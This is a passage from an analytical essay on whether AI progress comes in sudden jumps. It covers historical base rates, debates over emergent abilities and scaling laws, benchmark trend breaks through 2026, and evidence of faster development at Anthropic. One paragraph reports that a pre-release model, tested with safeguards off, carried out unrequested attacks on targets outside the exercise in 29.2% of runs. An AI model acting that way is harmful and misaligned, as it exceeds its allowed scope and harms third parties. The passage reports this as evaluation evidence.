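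To estimate timing, he measured how long each technology took to jump, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever came later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point. If a technology has a 10% chance of being such a technology and, if it is, a 9.5% chance of jumping within a given decade, its overall chance of jumping in that decade is about 1%. AI Impacts' rate gives the same figure.

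The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because Sempere's average includes only technologies that have already jumped. Leaving out those that will jump later makes the typical wait look too short and the yearly rate too high. He also accepts that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. But he thinks AI Impacts' robustness test excludes real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts didn't count that fall as robust, partly because prices had fallen by a similar amount not long before.

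### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

A base rate is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones, and Yudkowsky doubts that AI does. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he distinguishes two ways of using the historical record. One treats average rates of progress as evidence about how effort turns into results, which might apply to AI as well. The other puts AI in a category where jumps are rare and then demands very strong proof from anyone who expects one. He found it hard to tell which his opponents were doing. The distinction is fair, because the second use assumes that AI resembles past technologies, which is the point in dispute.

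AI Impacts replies that the base rate is a starting point, which should be revised if AI turns out to be different. It examined eleven arguments that AGI is unusually likely to involve a jump and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. It called the base rate "extremely low" when it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

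One of the eleven arguments deserves more weight in light of that survey. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts answers that new technologies replace old ones all the time, yet large jumps are rare, and people can often use the new technology alongside the old before it takes over. But the transatlantic plane and the missile both jumped in much the same way, improving without affecting the record until they crossed a threshold. This pattern is rare, but it accounts for at least two of the ten largest robust cases, so a forecaster should look for similar thresholds in AI.

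Sempere raised his own estimate to a 30% chance of AI ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does, a chance of perhaps 2% a year. Together those figures give about a 5% chance over ten years. He says he had no principled method and drew on his experience as a forecaster. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. A commenter replied that the model had continued a known relationship between size and performance, and Sempere agreed that the published charts suggested no jump in its accuracy at predicting text.

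The same discussion exposed a problem with the minimum size of jump that AI Impacts counts. A commenter imagined a five-year American AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, finishing the next day at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million. The biggest training runs were then growing fast enough to cover that ten-thousandfold increase in slightly less than four years, so AI Impacts' method would not count it even as a moderate jump. The survey was not designed to count jumps of two or three years, so a 1% chance of a century-sized jump gives little reassurance about them.

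Another commenter rejected the exercise, arguing that almost any development looks smooth once someone has dug through enough records. He suggested asking instead whether its effects were sudden for other groups, such as the Aztecs when large European ships arrived. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over his cases in this way, and that if he had, the true share of big jumps would be above 24%. But the objection matters more for an observer watching a rival, because AI Impacts tracks the best result known anywhere, so its base rate leaves out any apparent jump caused by late disclosure.

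## Laboratory experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers can train the same kind of language model at many sizes, or train hundreds of copies at one size, and record when each ability appears. This comes close to rerunning an invention to see whether it had to arrive as a jump, which nobody can do with the telegraph. Since 2022, researchers have used such experiments to argue over whether some abilities arrive without warning.

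### The finding that started the debate

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, and this trend has held over a more than ten-million-fold range of computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which scores did not improve smoothly. Models below a certain size did no better than guessing, and beyond that size scores rose steeply. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

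Wei and colleagues gave simple arithmetic as one example of an ability that appears suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation. The ability therefore did not appear at a fixed model size, and Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could let a smaller model gain an ability.

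Another of their examples, a test called Word in Context, shows how a run of failures can mislead. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

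A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), refers readers to a list of 137 abilities that appear suddenly. The list may overstate the number of separate jumps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a rival explanation, in which larger models steadily get better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions. This gradual improvement could cause sudden jumps in scores on many tests. The paper also notes that some researchers call any ability that a model was not explicitly trained for "emergent", whether or not it appeared suddenly.

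### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Take a task with 20 steps, where a model gets credit only if every step is right. If a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others:

chance of completing the task = (chance of getting one step right)^20

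| Success per step | Average steps right | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 of 20 | 82% |

A model that improves from 16 correct steps to nearly 20 has made modest progress by one measure but has gone from almost useless to fairly reliable by another.

This can produce a large jump under AI Impacts' formula. Suppose a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 40% to 20% to 10%. Its success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to 1.2% and then to 12.2%. The second gain is nearly ten times the first, so the formula gives a jump of about eight and a half years. The measure alone causes this apparent jump, since the error rate per step fell at a constant rate.

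Small tests make the problem worse. A model with a true success rate of 1.2% will fail every question on a 50-question test more often than not, and will seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden rise became a smooth one. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Finally, they created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models by giving credit only when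 a model classified several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They claimed that researchers' choices had created some of the reported emergent abilities, but did not rule out real ones.

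*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence, including scoring with partial credit, separating easy questions from hard ones, changing the prompts, and looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump.

Partial credit doesn't remove the forecaster's problem, because people often need the whole task done. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete a 20-step project half the time has to predict when success per step will reach 96.6%. Small errors in predicted success per step cause much larger errors in the forecast for the whole task. A 95% success rate per step gives 36% for the whole task, while 94% gives 29% and 96% gives 44%. This calculation also ignores how the steps of a real task affect one another. A model may notice and repair an early mistake, or the mistake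 may ruin everything that follows.

### Abrupt changes on smooth measures

Some jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models at successive stages of training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability placed on the right answer all started to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. The LaMDA result was the opposite, so the Brier score evidently removes jumps on some tasks but not others. A known loss threshold would help forecasters because loss is easy to extrapolate, but nobody can know where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it.

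Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points (seeds). The training problems went up to length 35, and the test problems were length 40. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The probability that a model would be in the successful group rose with size, mostly gradually. But researchers usually train only one model at each size, so a failure at one size followed by a success at the next can look like a sudden breakthrough.

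Suppose a third of training runs learn a skill at one model size and two-thirds learn it at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 44% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. The researcher also has an 11% chance of seeing the reverse, which would look as if the larger model had lost the skill.

To rule out a scoring effect, Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's loss on the worst symbol in each answer and still found the two groups. They found the same split in a more realistic setting. They scrambled the upper layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 80 ways and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero because they couldn't handle the multiple-choice format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20%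 all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times larger reliably reached that level at 10%.

The addition experiment showed one abrupt change across the whole population of models, when highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Training many small copies and looking for rare successes might therefore give earlier warning than training one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues did not try this on large models because it would cost far more.

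*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered a training run as much as choosing all the weights afresh. Havlík argues that neural networks have truly emergent properties, like other complex systems in nature, and that the dispute over scoring misses this. He may be right about what emergence is, but a forecaster can't tell from his argument when an ability will appear.

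### Predicting scores from smaller models

To predict a large model's test score, researchers usually train a series of small models and fit a curve showing how loss falls with computing power. They then fit a second curve relating loss to test score. They extend the first curve to the computing power planned for the large model and use the second to convert the predicted loss into a score. The first curve is usually reliable, but the second often isn't.

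Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or rose sharply late.

Some of this irregularity came from the experiments themselves. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean curve while the other's went up and down. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to show one. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make these predictions more reliable, as happened with neural network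 training.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem: each step in calculating the score weakens the relationship between performance and training computation. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write, which was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions in one science test. When they counted only the probability given to the listed options, the share fell to 40%. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the relationship again.

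Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct option has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found signs that forecasters might be able to predict the changes in the wrong options too. They also found that the Brier score, which can make a jump look smooth, did not restore the lost predictability.

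Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a curve in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores and losses of many publicly available models, then uses it to predict how a new model's scores will develop. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But a low average can hide a large miss on a single task, which is the error that matters most to someone worried about jumps. If 65 of the forecasts missed by one point and the last missed by 66, the average error would still be about two points.

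A score also depends on how people use the model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from both training computation and the length of the text given to the model. In tests on versions of Meta's Llama 2 adapted to read longer texts, the approach held across a ten-thousand-fold range of text lengths.

### Warning signs during training

A developer in the middle of a training run wants to know whether and when this particular model will acquire an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether changes inside the model could predict this. He worked alone, with a single consumer graphics card.

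Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If "Mrs Patel" has appeared once, a model can use induction to predict "Patel" after the next "Mrs". The part of the model that performs induction relies on a simpler part that tracks the previous word. Howe used the formation of that simpler part as his warning sign for induction.

He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. To count false alarms, he also trained 15 models that could never acquire induction, because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. He pre-registered the tests by publishing his rules and predictions before collecting the data.

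In all 30 models, the alarm went off before the ability appeared, and it never went off in the other 15. The median warning came 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on loss ranked the models just as well by when the ability appeared, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, and its warnings sometimes came after the ability had appeared.

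Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing the midpoint every time would have done fairly well, with an error of at most 875 steps. The alarm made the forecast much more precise. Howe used half of the 30 runs to turn each alarm into a forecast range 300 steps wide.

He then tested the method on new kinds of run. The last three tests below were blind, with the forecasting rule fixed before the runs existed:

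| Test | Arrivals within the forecast range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the original runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | none |

Howe also tried to make his alarm fail. He designed a language in which tracking the previous word was useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not acquire induction. As he had predicted, the alarm went off falsely in all ten. He had also registered a stricter rule that required early signs of copying behaviour at the same time. That rule gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

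Across all tests, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not acquire the ability. With only 33 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Howe adopted the revised rule in the table after another failure. When he halved either the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or the amount of text in each step, the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance more than doubled. A fixed forecast of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. Under his new rule, the ability is expected at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm went off. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the forecast would be between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule works under more conditions,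 but the range in this example is about four times as wide as the original one.

Several of Howe's other predictions failed. He had expected the simpler part to form even when the text contained no repetition, but it didn't. In earlier work on 466 runs of models that "grok" (memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule), a forecaster combining several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but it failed when Howe changed the training method. On one set of runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%. Another signal gave 34,200 steps of warning in early tests but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approaching ability.

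### From small models to frontier systems

Howe also looked for his warning sign in seven series of publicly released models of up to about a billion parameters. The simpler part formed before induction in all seven. This suggests the order isn't peculiar to his artificial languages, but it doesn't test the forecasts, because each public series contains only one run at each setting.

Howe says he has not shown that the method works on frontier systems. It needs a known precursor, and researchers haven't found one for most of the abilities people worry about. Frontier developers also train one very expensive model at a time, so they have no set of similar runs for calibrating a forecast and no blocked models for counting false alarms. Even if developers solved these problems, the warning would reach only people who can look inside the model during training, not those observing a rival from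 outside.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the scientific evidence on AI, says that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. It says researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions. Some ask whether a model has changed abruptly and can point to smooth improvement on many measures, while others ask when a model will be able to do a whole task, for which the score may stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

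The report's main example is a jump in models' ability to add large numbers, which came when people prompted them to work step by step. In Wei and colleagues' data, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers directly, whereas training LaMDA models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the models came from different families and were trained differently. Still, a better method can give an ability to a much smaller model, so an observer who judges a rival only by the size of its models or its stock of chips could miss the improvement.

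## Jumps in the measured record of released AI systems

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its scores show why people disagree about whether AI has jumped. It scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), thirteen months after GPT-5 scored 150. That gain works out to about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

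The ECI result is a fair test of the trend because Epoch AI fitted its line to data downloaded two days before Astra came out. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 1.7 points above the line, which put it about six weeks ahead of the trend. Part of its gain over the previous record was catching up, because Claude Fable 5 had held that record since June with 162.5, while the line had risen to 165 by late August.

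The yearly rate depends on where the comparison starts. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's line, but GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, was about two points below the line. Progress from GPT-5 Pro to Astra was 18 points a year. A line through all the record-setting models is less sensitive to the choice of starting point than a comparison of two models.

### Why a steady index can accompany a leap

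Test scores don't rise in proportion to ability. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the formula for combining mathematics tests is:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where a model is far too weak for the question, steep in the middle, and flat again near full marks.

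Suppose ARC-AGI-3 scores followed this curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which set the early record of 0.5%, has an ECI score of about 155, so Astra is 12 points ahead of it. If the curve passes through both results, equal steps in ability give very unequal steps in score:

| ECI score | ARC-AGI-3 score on the curve |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 159 | 3.4% |
| 163 | 19.5% |
| 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 5, with an ECI score of 161.6, actually reached 30% in July, when the curve would have given it about 11%. Models evidently got better at these games faster than their general scores implied, at least for a while. But most of the apparent suddenness is to be expected, because designers of a new test usually pick tasks that current models fail, so its record starts at the flat bottom of the curve. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend, so AI Impacts' formula can't express its rise as years of earlier progress.

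The ECI is an index that combines dozens of tests, so a large jump in one ability may hardly change it. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, needs a measure of that ability as well as the index.

Astra has a second ARC-AGI-3 score from the same day, 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, meaning the software that shows the model the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation got 62.7% with a standard harness it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores.

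On the curve above, going from 62.7% to 99.9% corresponds to about 13 ECI points, slightly more than the whole rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. The comparison is rough because scores near 100% are a poor measure of ability, but it suggests that a harness can matter as much as six months of new models. A trend chart therefore needs a fixed harness, since putting July's 30% next to September's 99.9% would mix gains from better models with gains from a better harness. For estimating what a rival's system can do, however, the relevant harness is the best one the rival has, which outsiders may never see.

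The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in between Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and the Tier 4 set had gone from 50 problems to 43. But corrections on that scale could not account for most of the rise.

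Astra's score meant it had solved 42 of the 43 problems. It then solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, and Tier 4 took 14 months. This is why Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index.

### The trend break of 2024

The clearest change in the ECI record is a speed-up that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. To find the date, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new best score. It fitted two straight lines that met at a bend, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and chose the one that left the smallest errors.

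A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures, AIC and BIC, that penalise each extra adjustable number. Both favoured the bend, and the BIC result amounts to a likelihood ratio of 5.7, which would move someone from even odds to 85% confidence in it. Epoch AI also resampled the data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. These results probably overstate the evidence for the bend a little, because the penalty treats the bend's date as one adjustable number even though Epoch AI searched thousands of dates to find it.

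The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, just after that range ends.

The mismatch may come from the method, which required the two lines to meet and so could show a change of pace but not a sudden step. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. If the real change was a step in September, a fit that allows only a bend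 would therefore date the change too early.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested this more directly. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, on four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts because a flexible curve can fit past data closely but still forecast badly. It also ran a version that filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

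Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best overall across the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already warned that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

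The fourth measure, from a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that showed acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and therefore convenient for training. The break is well established in those fields, but there is little evidence for other kinds of work.

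### How long a break takes to show

Suppose the best score has been rising by 15 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 30. Suppose also that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. After a month, the new trend is only 1.25 points above the old one, well within the scatter. The gap reaches 4 points, or two standard deviations, after

4 ÷ (30 − 15) = 0.27 years

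or slightly more than three months. Smaller changes take far longer. If the pace rose by only 30%, to 19.5 points a year, the gap would take almost 11 months to reach 4 points.

Even then, an observer would have few data points. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model set the ECI record about once every seven weeks, so an observer would see about two records in three months. False alarms are also a problem. If scores follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, each new model has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above the line. Over 13 record-setting models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

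The scatter in this example is also on the low side. For early September 2026, the top of Epoch AI's range was 5.5 points above its line. If the pace doubled, the trend would take nearly five months to climb that far.

Reasoning models arrived on a similar timetable. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, near the top of the 90% range for the older kind of model, 127 to 138. The full o1 model came out three months later and scored 142.7, clearly above the range, which by then ended at 139. Epoch AI estimated these ranges in 2026, using later data that observers in 2024 did not have.

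In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) suggests that AI's acceleration may itself be increasing, which he calls a "jolt", and he built a program to detect this. In tests on computer-generated data with little noise, the program caught 95% of the jolts with 5% false alarms. When the data had a lot of noise, it caught 85% with 15% false alarms. He used no real benchmark scores and says that testing the idea on them must wait for suitable data.

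Orban also defines a jolt too broadly. His criterion is a sustained positive third derivative, which ordinary exponential growth has too. He acknowledges that doubling times need not shorten during a jolt, though shortening doubling times are what most people mean by faster-than-exponential growth. Noise would also make jolts hard to measure, because estimating a third derivative requires taking differences three times, and each step magnifies random error. If four evenly spaced scores each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, their third difference has a standard deviation of about 9 points. For now, the proposal adds no evidence that AI is accelerating.

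### METR's doubling times and the limit of its tasks

In January 2026, METR updated its original seven-month doubling time using a revised set of tasks, and the answer depended heavily on the starting year:

| Period starting in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A trend break in 2024 would produce this pattern, since a later start leaves out more of the slow years. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cutting the horizon at the end of a two-year period by 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

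Later estimates are somewhat slower. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, and Anthropic both estimate a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year, though AISI's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year. It calls it "a bit suspicious" that AI companies' revenue and the effective computing power behind their models are growing at about the same rate, but describes coincidence as the more likely explanation.

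The main difficulty is that the tasks are now nearly too easy for the best models. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it usually can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

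That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier, whereas the trend predicted half a doubling in that time. The extra half doubling equals two months of progress, a jump far too small to detect with so wide an interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

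The size of a measured jump also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours was a record in late 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the new model was a real jump. It converts the gain in ECI score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, that is about eight and a half months of progress, or six and a half more than the two months that passed. The essay also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which the model completed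 two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

METR's measurement can't confirm this. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview and says figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia gives METR's longest horizon as roughly 17 hours in April 2026. A true horizon of 17 hours would put Mythos Preview half a doubling ahead of Opus 4.6 and exactly on a four-month trend, while 87 hours would put it far above the trend. The 87-hour figure also assumes that the past relationship between ECI scores and time horizons holds in a range where nobody has been able to check it.

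The public ECI record shows no jump for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models doesn't include Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the record later that April with 161.7, only 1.6 points above the line, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came even closer to the line in June. Fable 5 was an ordinary step up from the best model then available from any company, but it scored 4.8 points more than Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, a jump of three to four months in the 12 days between their releases.

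The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump may come from cybersecurity. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported progress on its cyber tasks above the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides supporting evidence from outside the laboratory, reporting that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

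Those disclosures are hard to dismiss as a quirk of a test, but they also depend on how many organisations were looking for flaws and when they published. A model only somewhat better than its predecessor could cause a surge in disclosures if many organisations began using it at once, especially on old code that nobody had searched as thoroughly before.

The Next Web reported in September that AISI had tested a pre-release Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack through other organisations' software against targets outside the exercise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was 6.3%. Astra's higher rate could mean that it is more capable, more inclined to attack, or both.

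### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR published the most direct recent evidence of acceleration on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI and estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

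Unreleased models explain part of the difference between this finding and the steady public trend. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

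Anthropic's released models had also begun to improve faster. On Epoch AI's scores, the company's best model improved by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio falls to 1.5 if the second period runs to late July, when Claude Opus 5 came out with a score just below Fable 5's. About three of the 16 points gained from September to June came from catching up with OpenAI, so one company's best score can speed up by more than the industry's does.

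METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Thomas writes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more with the choice of method.

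Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's access makes its estimate more informative than a trend drawn from public scores alone, but its wide range deserves as much attention as the doubling.

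Data from everyday work point to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier.

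Naam's finding doesn't contradict METR's, since he relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google and on a different kind of task. Data from real use have their own bias. If staff give AI harder jobs as it improves, its success rate could stay level while its ability rises. But if the ordinary tasks AI completes were getting longer as quickly as the benchmarks suggest, OpenAI's figures should have shown some sign of it, and Naam found much less growth over those four months than the charts predicted.

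## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many AI forecasts rest on people's judgment rather than on extrapolated trends. Several contests and surveys have recorded these judgments using precise questions with deadlines, so researchers can count how often AI progressed faster than informed people expected. A forecaster's surprise is weaker evidence of a jump than a break in a trend, because people can also misjudge a trend that never changed.

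### The contest that missed MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, an online forecasting platform, predicted the scores for 30 June of each of the next four years and competed for $5,000 per question. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do.

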